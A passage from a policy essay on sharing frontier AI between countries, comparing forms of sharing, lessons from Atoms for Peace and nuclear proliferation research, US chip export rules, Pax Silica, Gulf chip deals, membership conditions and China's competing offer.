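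- Benefit sharing: the countries that gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to poorer members. Recipients help to design the programmes and choose among subsidised access, help with adapting models to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash.
- Nonproliferation: members keep high-risk models away from non-members through better security for model weights, export controls and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

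Each commitment would be hard to keep without the others. Safety rules take companies time and money, so a country outside the agreement could attract them with looser rules. Nonproliferation makes that harder, because a developer that moved there could not get the chips. But nonproliferation also requires members to give up sales, and some to give up the hope of a frontier industry of their own. Benefit sharing compensates them. Safety rules in turn make benefit sharing easier, because a country can share a model more confidently once somebody has tested it.

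A central body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international regulator govern their AI companies directly. He relies instead on inspections by the central body, members' reviews of one another, and the intelligence and diplomacy of the most powerful members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

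The threat of expulsion works only if the member has not already received everything it wants. If the agreement gives a country 20,000 advanced chips and the weights of a strong model, and the country leaves two years later, it can go on using both, including for military purposes. It loses only future deliveries, and the earlier ones have already defeated the purpose of nonproliferation. If the country had instead used 20,000 chips in another member's data centre, its access would have ended when it left. O'Keefe therefore wants sharing to empower recipients and also to survive their defection, but he leaves the design of such a scheme open.

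He acknowledges other gaps in the plan. It works best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may be reluctant to enforce rules against their own military projects. Nobody yet knows how to verify, at an acceptable cost, what other countries do with their chips. And if China succeeded in building an independent chip industry, the agreement would be much weaker unless China joined it.

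### Resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out the options more fully than O'Keefe. A country can share the resources for developing AI (compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods), access to AI systems, or the money earned from AI.

Sharing the benefits of AI can serve three aims. The first is to raise incomes in poorer countries and support workers whom AI displaces. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state may want allies, markets for its companies or support for its rules. These aims favour different forms of sharing. A finance ministry fighting poverty may prefer cash, while a country that wants self-determination needs engineers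 and compute. A leading state that wants influence has reason to offer access to its own products, because it benefits when recipients depend on them, even though that dependence worries the recipients.

Sharing one resource often achieves little without the rest. A country that receives chips also has to keep its engineers, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that, as of 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Money is more flexible, but nobody has an obvious reason to hand it over. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would have worked similarly, but the company abandoned it in its 2025 restructuring. Companies can make such a promise most easily before the profits exist, but they may regret it afterwards, so it needs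 to be legally binding from the start.

Markets may also spread some of AI's benefits unaided. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month. This was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast. A donor that subsidises today's models might pay for something that will soon be nearly free. Money for electricity and internet connections is less likely to be wasted, and it adds little to anyone's military power.

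Sharing can also affect whether a country joins the race to build frontier AI. In an invented example, racing costs a country 15, winning is worth 100 and its chance of winning is 20 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5, while staying out is worth nothing. If the leaders offer a share of their proceeds worth 10 to countries that stay out, staying out becomes the better choice. But if they share chips and training methods that raise the country's chance of winning to 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25, which is more than the 10 offered for staying out. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of AI competition in which sharing technology intensifies a race for this reason.

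### Six forms of sharing compared

The table compares six forms of sharing for a middle-income country with reliable internet but no frontier developer. Reserved computing capacity means a guaranteed share of a data centre that someone else runs. The ratings are judgments that draw on the advantages and risks Dennis and colleagues describe.

| Form | Value to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Risk of military diversion | Independence gained |
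|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | High, because it can pay for anything on sale | Easy for future payments, impossible for past ones | Moderate, since money can pay for arms | Moderate: the recipient sets priorities, but suppliers decide what to sell |
| Finished products | High for particular needs, such as a drug | Easy for future deliveries, unless the recipient can make the product itself | Very low in most cases | Low, but higher with a licence to manufacture |
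| Hosted access | High across many tasks | Immediate | Low to moderate, depending on filters and monitoring | Low |
| Reserved computing capacity | High if the country has engineers | Immediate if the data centre is abroad | Moderate, because the operator sees the amount of use more easily than its purpose | Moderate |
| Chips | High if the country has engineers, data and power | Very hard after delivery | High | High until the chips become outdated |
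| Open weights | High if the country has enough compute to run the model | Impossible | High, and the same for every country | High for that model, none for its successors |

Among the forms of sharing that carry real military risk, those that are easiest to withdraw give the recipient the least independence, which protects the giver but leaves the recipient exposed. For example, a health ministry whose 200 radiologists read 10,000 scans a day might adopt a hosted model and, over five years, not replace the half who retire. If the supplier then cut off access in a quarrel over tariffs, the remaining radiologists could read only 5,000 scans a day, and patients would be worse off than if the ministry had refused the offer. The threat of a cutoff might by itself be enough to win the quarrel. Dennis and colleagues warn of both dangers.

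Engineers cannot remove this problem, because the switch that stops a defector also lets a supplier bully a loyal customer. But an agreement can regulate who may use the switch and why. O'Keefe suggests that members adopt procedures to check the unilateral impulses of the most powerful among them. Such procedures could, for instance, require evidence of misuse and a vote by several members before anyone cut off a service, and keep medical services running during a dispute. Requiring evidence and a vote would slow the response to real misuse, so an agreement might allow an emergency suspension that lapses unless the other members confirm it.

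Sharing finished products avoids much of the problem. A giver can permanently license a new malaria drug and teach a local factory to make it. If the recipient later leaves the agreement, it keeps the drug but has gained no weapon, so the giver doesn't need the right to withdraw it. The recipient doesn't have to fear losing the drug in a trade dispute. This suggests sharing low-risk benefits permanently and keeping access revocable for general-purpose systems, which are more useful and more dangerous.

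Dennis and colleagues see a similar opportunity for narrow AI applications in health care, farming and public services. They suggest paying for them with prizes or advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody develops it. The main drawback is that donors may choose the wrong products. A country with a general model can work on problems that no donor has noticed, which it can't do with a shipment of drugs.

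### Open weights as a form of sharing

Open weights give countries that freedom without making them depend on a supplier. A ministry can download a model for free, without negotiating a subsidy or proving its loyalty, and local programmers can adapt it to languages that its developer ignored. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times. But running a large model for a whole school system still takes a lot of compute.

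Open weights are a problem for the coalition strategy because anyone can download them. A weapons laboratory in Beijing can use weights published for a clinic in Nairobi, so a coalition cannot use open weights to reward its members or keep them from its rivals. Hosted access therefore suits a coalition better, regardless of what its members would prefer.

How much the release of a model's weights helps a rival depends on what the rival already has. If a Chinese company has published a model of equal ability, an American release adds little to the Chinese army's power and gives other countries a second source. One possible rule would be to release weights once an equivalent model is freely available elsewhere. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so the wait would be short. But if export controls worked as Anthropic hopes and the United States moved two years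 ahead, other countries would wait about two years for the form of sharing that gives them the most independence.

The rule also fails when matching a rival's model doesn't make a release safe. The first open model that can help an amateur make a pathogen will be dangerous whoever publishes it, and nobody can recall it.

### Atoms for Peace and the Indian reactor

O'Keefe took his title from an earlier attempt to share a dangerous technology. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took several years to set up, so the United States began without it. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

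According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, within a year of the Atoms for Peace speech the United States was training foreign scientists, had declassified hundreds of studies and had signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. It also helped countries build small research reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the United States distributed more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under these and related programmes. American officials acted partly out of generosity, but they also feared that the Soviet Union would offer nuclear help first and win over the developing world.

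India was a prize in that contest. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply it with a research reactor, later named Cirus, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. The Arms Control Association dates the heavy water sale to February 1955, while a declassified US State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, dates the agreement to 1956. India promised to use the heavy water only for research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. The reactor started up in 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test.

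The promise failed partly because the two sides disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard the use of Cirus plutonium in any nuclear explosive as peaceful. India still tested a device on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) records that the safeguards on the reactor were lax and that American intelligence had given India a low priority. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment after the test, but the Soviet Union took its place. An AI agreement that allowed only "civilian" use would have the same weaknesses if there were little inspection and a rival supplier were available.

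The amount of aid was a poor guide to the danger. The United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974. Three-quarters of this went to a power station at Tarapur, but the plutonium came mostly from the research reactor.

Atoms for Peace also created much of the system used to prevent other countries from building nuclear weapons, including the IAEA and the practice of inspecting nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association credits that system with detecting and stopping diversions to military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. A fair judgment would compare the programme with what would have happened without it, and the Soviet Union was ready to export nuclear technology anyway.

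### Did civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. If AI works the same way, teaching engineers might be risky too, although it looks like one of the safest things to share.

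Fuhrmann's finding is open to doubt because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to him. In separate research, Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. On that evidence, the choice of what to share would matter more than the decision to share at all.

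Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the related claim that countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. He found 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes and never pursued a bomb. Only five countries began a power programme before a weapons programme, and of these only Argentina already had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began.

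He then compared the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in any given year, which was 0.51 per cent with a power reactor running or under construction and 0.20 per cent without one. The first figure represents only about four cases in 780 yearly observations. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes weapons easier to build. After Miller allowed for this, a nuclear power programme raised the odds by a statistically insignificant 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Among countries that sought weapons, four of nine with power programmes succeeded, compared with three of eight without.

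These numbers are too small to prove that reactors are harmless, but they make a strong effect unlikely. Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors get a view of what the country is doing, and the country has more to lose from sanctions because it needs imported fuel. Miller argues in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that the threat of losing American supplies is an important reason Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

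Miller's study leaves out research reactors, including Cirus, so it does not refute Fuhrmann's. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor in the period he studied. The two findings are consistent if aid spreads useful skills everywhere but gives suppliers lasting leverage only where a country comes to rely on them. Hosted access is the form of AI sharing most like a power station that needs regular fuel, while a shipment of chips is more like Cirus, which India could keep using after its promise had broken down.

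That leverage shrinks when other suppliers compete. Miller warns that American influence has declined along with the American nuclear industry, and advises against making every customer renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers can turn to Russia instead. Whoever shares AI faces the same limit, since a country that finds the conditions humiliating can use a Chinese model.

### Benefits that fell short

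The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned Atoms for Peace into a formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer states believe that the richer ones enforced the ban on weapons more keenly than they shared the peaceful technology.

Syria's delegate made a typical complaint at a treaty conference in 2000, according to a United Nations record. He recalled that developing countries had agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely because they expected to benefit from nuclear technology in farming, medicine and industry. Syria is not an ideal source for this complaint, since according to data Miller uses, it began pursuing nuclear weapons in the same year. An article in the IAEA's bulletin provides better support. It reviewed a decade of cooperation and found that direct transfers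 between countries had been limited and that some were really commercial contracts. It also found that cooperation among groups of countries had been insignificant, apart from the agency's own work.

Part of the reason is how members pay for that work. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) explains that the agency's technical cooperation fund relies on voluntary contributions. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2024) reports that budget limits keep the agency from meeting all its members' needs. But the Vienna Group of Ten, made up of mostly wealthy treaty members, points out that 146 IAEA members have taken part in technical cooperation, including 35 of the world's least developed countries. That figure shows how widely the programme reaches, but not how much each country received.

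O'Keefe knows of these complaints and argues that AI benefits will have to be more ambitious. Making the funding as binding as the restrictions would help. If members owed fixed contributions each year, and poorer members could relax some of their obligations when the money did not arrive, the contributors would have a reason to pay.

### Where chips differ from uranium

The nuclear comparison helps with the politics of sharing but is less reliable on the technology. O'Keefe concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them costs civilians much more. Several other differences affect what a country can safely share:

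- Nuclear fuel has a physical property that separates most peaceful uses from weapons. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent. A chip that designs drugs is the same as a chip that designs missiles.
- Reactors use up their fuel, so a supplier keeps some leverage by controlling the next delivery. A chip goes on working for years after a quarrel with the supplier, although newer chips gradually make it less competitive.
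- Inspectors can weigh uranium and look for traces of enrichment. They can count chips too, but a calculation leaves no residue to show what it was for. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.
- A bomb always needs a certain amount of nuclear material, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI ability. A shipment that is safe today may not be safe in three years.

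AI is easier to share than nuclear technology because suppliers often don't have to place dangerous equipment on foreign soil, as nuclear exporters did. A hospital, for example, can use a distant data centre over the internet without owning anything in it.

Hardware might close part of the gap. Engineers have proposed chips that could provide proof of what kind of work they had done, or that would not run outside an approved setting, which would let a supplier make a chip unusable after delivery. O'Keefe says nobody knows whether such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded attacker. If they did, owning chips would bring less independence than it does now, because the supplier could disable them even in the recipient's own data centres.

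### Proposed institutions and money pledged

Several writers have proposed institutions to manage this sharing. In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. Ho's group recognised that many of those countries need more than a model, and that the partnership might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The partnership would be better suited to providing hosted access and finished products than to distributing model weights.

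Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic plan the same year, a multinational consortium called MAGIC. Its members would build the most advanced AI together in one secure facility, prohibit anyone else from doing so and share the benefits among themselves. This would end the race between members, but only by deliberately creating a monopoly, so much would depend on who voted in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines four further models, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and how control of compute could help each one work.

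Dennis and colleagues describe more modest arrangements. Countries could pool compute, as European states pooled money for the CERN physics laboratory, and let researchers from poorer countries apply to use it. A global fund could make grants, or buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, so that its income would rise as AI transformed the economy. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the money through existing aid programmes. This last option is the simplest, but only 5 of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target for aid in 2023, and the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

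The sums on record are small. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million, or about $100 million, to AI for development in Africa. The US partnership on inclusive AI pledged a similar amount. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign buyers of American AI, enough for about 27 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each. The first two figures are pledges and the third is credit that buyers have to repay, so none of them measures benefits received.

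The larger public investments in compute, such as the American and British research resources and the European Union's supercomputers, mostly serve researchers in rich countries. Dennis and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme. They hoped a planned United Nations dialogue on AI governance might negotiate one, but the General Assembly established the dialogue in August 2025 as a forum for discussion, with no compute or money of its own to distribute.

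## Which countries are let in and on what terms

There is no global scheme for sharing AI, so most countries must choose between the terms that the United States and China offer. Countries aligned with neither are called swing states, and both powers care most about which AI supplier they choose.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Sam Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), written after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, describes three strategies the United States could follow towards such countries.

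A strategy of control would keep the best chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of allies: the English-speaking intelligence partners, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and perhaps a few other advanced democracies. It would exclude India, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its supporters worry that a government with a data centre on its soil could steal the weights or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also argue that a race among four or five powers would leave each less time for safety testing than a race between two. Control makes most sense if powerful AI arrives soon and suddenly, because even a short lead would then be very valuable.

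Under a strategy of diffusion, American companies would sell as much as they can as fast as they can. Customers rarely change cloud provider, so the first seller in a country tends to keep the business. Supporters cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly lost British firms sales. Many supporters, including chipmakers, Meta and venture capital firms, would profit from the policy. The strategy assumes that AI will spread through economies and armies over decades, as electricity did. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that with technologies of this kind, power goes to the countries that use them most widely, regardless of who invented them.

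Leverage means trading access for concessions. O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, an analyst then at the RAND research institute, would ask only for safety measures, such as reporting AI accidents, guarding model weights and checking who rents a data centre. Others would ask a country to abandon Huawei, cancel military exercises with China or support American positions at the United Nations. Leverage depends more on buyers having no other supplier than on the speed of AI progress. Its supporters want to bargain now because they expect buyers to have more alternatives as China makes more chips. One industry source told Winter-Levy that a chip quota for each country would become a "trustometer", an official ranking of how far Washington trusted each one.

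Two years later, events have supported parts of all three strategies. Supporters of control were right about the pace of progress, as Mythos Preview's hacking abilities showed in April 2026. But the leading models have not pulled far ahead of the best open-weight ones. Two years is too short to refute Ding and Dafoe, because they were writing about whole economies. Still, their view does little to help a hospital or power company that has to defend itself against a model like Mythos Preview this year.

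If the forecasts of Huawei's output are right, buyers of large data centres will depend on American chips more than many people expected in 2024, so Washington can bargain hard with them. It can't ask for much in exchange for access to a model that is three months ahead of a free Chinese alternative.

### The rule with the chip caps

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to combine the three strategies in one regulation, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as a balance between controlling technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals between governments. It sorted the world into three tiers: the United States and 18 close allies, the countries of concern such as China, and everyone else. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security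 and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits, counted in the advanced chips of the time:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the 18 allied countries | None |
| Small orders, such as those from universities and hospitals | About 1,700 chips without a licence, not counted towards any cap |
| All ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country together | 50,000 chips |
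| The same, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips |
| A company from a middle-tier country with trusted status | 320,000 chips over two years |
| A company from an allied country with trusted status | Up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country |

At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the exemption for small orders covered purchases of up to about $64 million, which is more than a hospital is likely to need. The basic cap allowed each country about $1.9 billion of hardware, enough for one very large training cluster if the country put all its chips in one place.

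The tiers followed alliances and technological ties more than democracy. All 18 allies were democracies, but Switzerland, Portugal, Poland and Israel were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies from anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo could apply for national trusted status. Applicants had to show they could protect the chips from theft and hacking. The White House named mass surveillance among the dangers of AI, but none of the mechanisms it listed required buyers to renounce the practice.

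The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, with the rule on remote access to chips.

### Exporting the American "stack"

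The Trump administration first turned towards spreading American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. In *The Other AI Race*, published the same month, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) urged the government to put AI exports at the centre of its dealings with the Global South.

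Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has promised buyers "meaningful AI sovereignty". NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* quotes him on the infrastructure that American companies build abroad: "They build it; it's yours." The same article argues that wide sales conflict with tight security, and the November 2026 rule supports this. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, so a buyer there may own its data centre but still needs Washington's permission to receive more chips.

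### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI. Published lists differ by a name or two. Sorted by V-Dem's classification, the members are roughly these:

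- **Closed autocracies:** Qatar and the UAE.
- **Electoral autocracies:** El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Singapore.
- **Democracies:** Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The European Union has also signed. Canada and Taiwan are only observers, although both are democracies and the chip supply depends on Taiwan. Saudi Arabia is not a member, nor is any African country.

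The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and requires no payments, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, said in IANS's *AI security* (2026) that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". The separate AI statement, however, commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of O'Keefe's plan, which requires members to regulate frontier AI.

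The benefits of joining are also uncertain. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March 2026, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or how much had been spent. Membership does not guarantee chips either. On 15 November 2026, Singapore and nine other members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which calls them "aligned partners". On the same day, the Commerce Department released the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore.

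India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, four of those ten signatories, are autocracies by V-Dem's measure. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the members promised to protect sensitive technology from theft and to keep ports, power grids and networks out of hostile control. A government could keep all these promises while using AI to spy on its critics. In 2024 Helberg described the choice between American and Chinese AI as one between privacy and free speech on one side and surveillance and censorship on the other. But the group he now leads does not choose its members by their record on privacy or free speech.

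### The Gulf states as partners

The UAE and Saudi Arabia offer American AI companies the money, land and energy they need most. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company. G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment while the American and UAE governments negotiated over chips.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia as partners in its first stage. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the finished campus could run 2.5 million chips, or 50 times the basic cap under the earlier diffusion rule. Washington has approved much smaller exports to Gulf companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips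 each, though a GB300 is several times as powerful as the chips the diffusion rule used as the unit for its caps.

The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those at home. American companies are to operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus, so they can see who their customers are and cut them off. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November approvals, but its announcement didn't explain who would inspect the sites or what would happen after a violation.

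Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway and would otherwise turn to China. Saudi Arabia was already forming joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and, according to Winter-Levy, had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. But the argument is weaker for chips than for models. China could not make enough advanced chips for itself in 2024, and Huawei's projected output suggests that China still has few to spare. Because the Gulf states had only a weak alternative to American chips, Washington could probably have demanded more.

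Critics of selling AI chips to Gulf states mostly fear theft and seizure. Chinese spies may find it easier to work in the Gulf than in the United States, and a host government has physical access to the machines. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter and stole sensitive information in 2014 and 2015, even without hosting a data centre. A large enough campus would also give the host government bargaining power over the United States, because American companies would need the capacity. Members of Congress have also objected to the sales, accusing the UAE of arming a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. The United States could have made the sales conditional on the UAE ending any such support.

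These deals overlap with private financial interests. In 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Anthropic, which argues for denying AI to autocracies, took money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund the same year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a leaked memo that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

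The Gulf deals are compatible with one part of the case for a democratic lead, preventing military domination by China, because the UAE has about 11 million people and no prospect of conquering the world. They are much harder to reconcile with another part, preventing permanent repression. The chips give a closed autocracy the computing power for the surveillance that Amodei describes, and a ruler doesn't need a frontier laboratory to use it. American operators could refuse such work on the machines they run, but they have no such control over chips that G42 or Humain owns. A government that makes these sales can therefore defend its strategy as containing China, but not as denying AI to authoritarian states.

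### Four possible conditions of entry

Membership could depend on whether a country is an ally, is a democracy, follows safety rules or accepts a ban on AI-powered repression. Alliance is the easiest condition to apply because NATO's membership is already known. It would give military secrets to governments that already share them with each other. But it would also admit Türkiye, an electoral autocracy, and exclude Switzerland, a neutral democracy, so it can't support the moral argument for the coalition.

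A democracy test fits that argument better. It also offers some protection against a later change of government, if Aschenbrenner is right that democracies correct their mistakes. The practical problem is India, which V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy and most diplomats call the world's largest democracy. Excluding India would leave out 1.4 billion people, but admitting it despite V-Dem's rating would make it hard to refuse other countries. Regimes can also change after the chips have arrived. O'Keefe's plan starts with democracies but leaves open whether only democracies may join.

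Safety rules govern what a country does with frontier AI, regardless of its form of government. An autocracy can guard model weights and test for biological dangers as well as a democracy can, and has every reason to. Including autocracies may make everyone safer, because a careless laboratory is dangerous in any country. But a safe model may still be useful for repression. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel proposes adding standards of transparent governance that are incompatible with authoritarian control. He considers this a more durable goal than claiming that American AI promotes democracy.

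Amodei's 2026 proposal, which would admit any country that met the coalition's standards, comes closest to the fourth condition. A ban on AI-powered repression targets the harm itself, so patients and businesses would not lose access because of a small change in a democracy score. But the ban would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors could examine police contracts, as Beraja and colleagues did in China, but a government that expected inspections could stop publishing them. The members would also have to judge one another, and the United States has not yet adopted the safeguards that Amodei proposes for it.

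The conditions for access should depend on what the coalition is sharing. A leukaemia drug needs no political test. For hosted access, safety rules and a ban on repressive uses may be enough, because the supplier can respond to violations. Chips and weights are hard or impossible to recall, so a recipient should also have courts, a press or an opposition able to expose misuse after inspections end. By that standard, hospitals and companies in the UAE could use American models, but G42 should not own tens of thousands of the best chips. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* proposes a similar division by capability, with wide distribution below the frontier and revocable access to the most advanced systems.

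### China's competing offer

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. The plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source development and help for developing countries to build their own AI. At the launch, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation's members now include Singapore and Kazakhstan, which also belong to Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeated the charge by calling the declaration's signatories "an exclusive small circle".

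The charge is partly fair, because American rules decide who may buy the best chips and most countries had no part in writing them. But China's openness also suits its position. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that China is behind in both compute and models, so it has no realistic way to restrict exports yet. A supplier in second place gains customers by giving its models away and loses little. If Chinese companies reached the frontier, they might withhold their best models, as Anthropic says some already do. China is also no more willing than the United States to let foreigners govern its AI companies.

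Cheap finance may matter as much as free models. China has used it to sell other technologies. *The Closing Window to Win, Part I*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that a state bank lent three Chinese green-technology firms 81 billion yuan, and that Huawei was training Saudi officials in 5G as early as 2019. The foundation wants the US government to promote AI exports more vigorously, so it has reason to stress China's success.

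The best evidence of uptake concerns open-weight models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a new version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen; earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google. Microsoft, which competes with Chinese suppliers, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. This shows demand for models that are free and easy to adapt, but it is weaker evidence of Chinese influence, since users can run a downloaded model without its maker's permission, often on American chips. Singapore, for example, adopted Alibaba's model and signed Helberg's declarations within a year.

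### What the swing states ask for

Indian leaders want access without dependence. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems and for access for all, especially in the Global South. India nonetheless wanted a place in Pax Silica, the American group. Opposition politicians criticised India's absence from the founding members, and the country joined in February 2026, while hosting the next AI summit.

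African governments have mainly asked for the means to build AI themselves. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy emphasises skills, local data, languages and computing infrastructure. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African countries proposed a $60 billion AI fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. That is about 600 times what Britain and its partners committed to AI for development in Africa. The American package therefore seems poorly suited to the continent, since it offers complete systems to buyers who are mostly short of money, electricity and engineers.

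Southeast Asian governments want investment and freedom to set their own rules. Their 2024 regional guide to AI governance is voluntary and leaves regulation to each country. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host an industrial zone for it. In May, the head of the Philippine agency responsible said that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had wanted legal certainty for investors. A government's signature on such an agreement is poor evidence of what its people want. Philippine farmers' groups, for example, called the zone a "massive sellout" and fear losing land to it.

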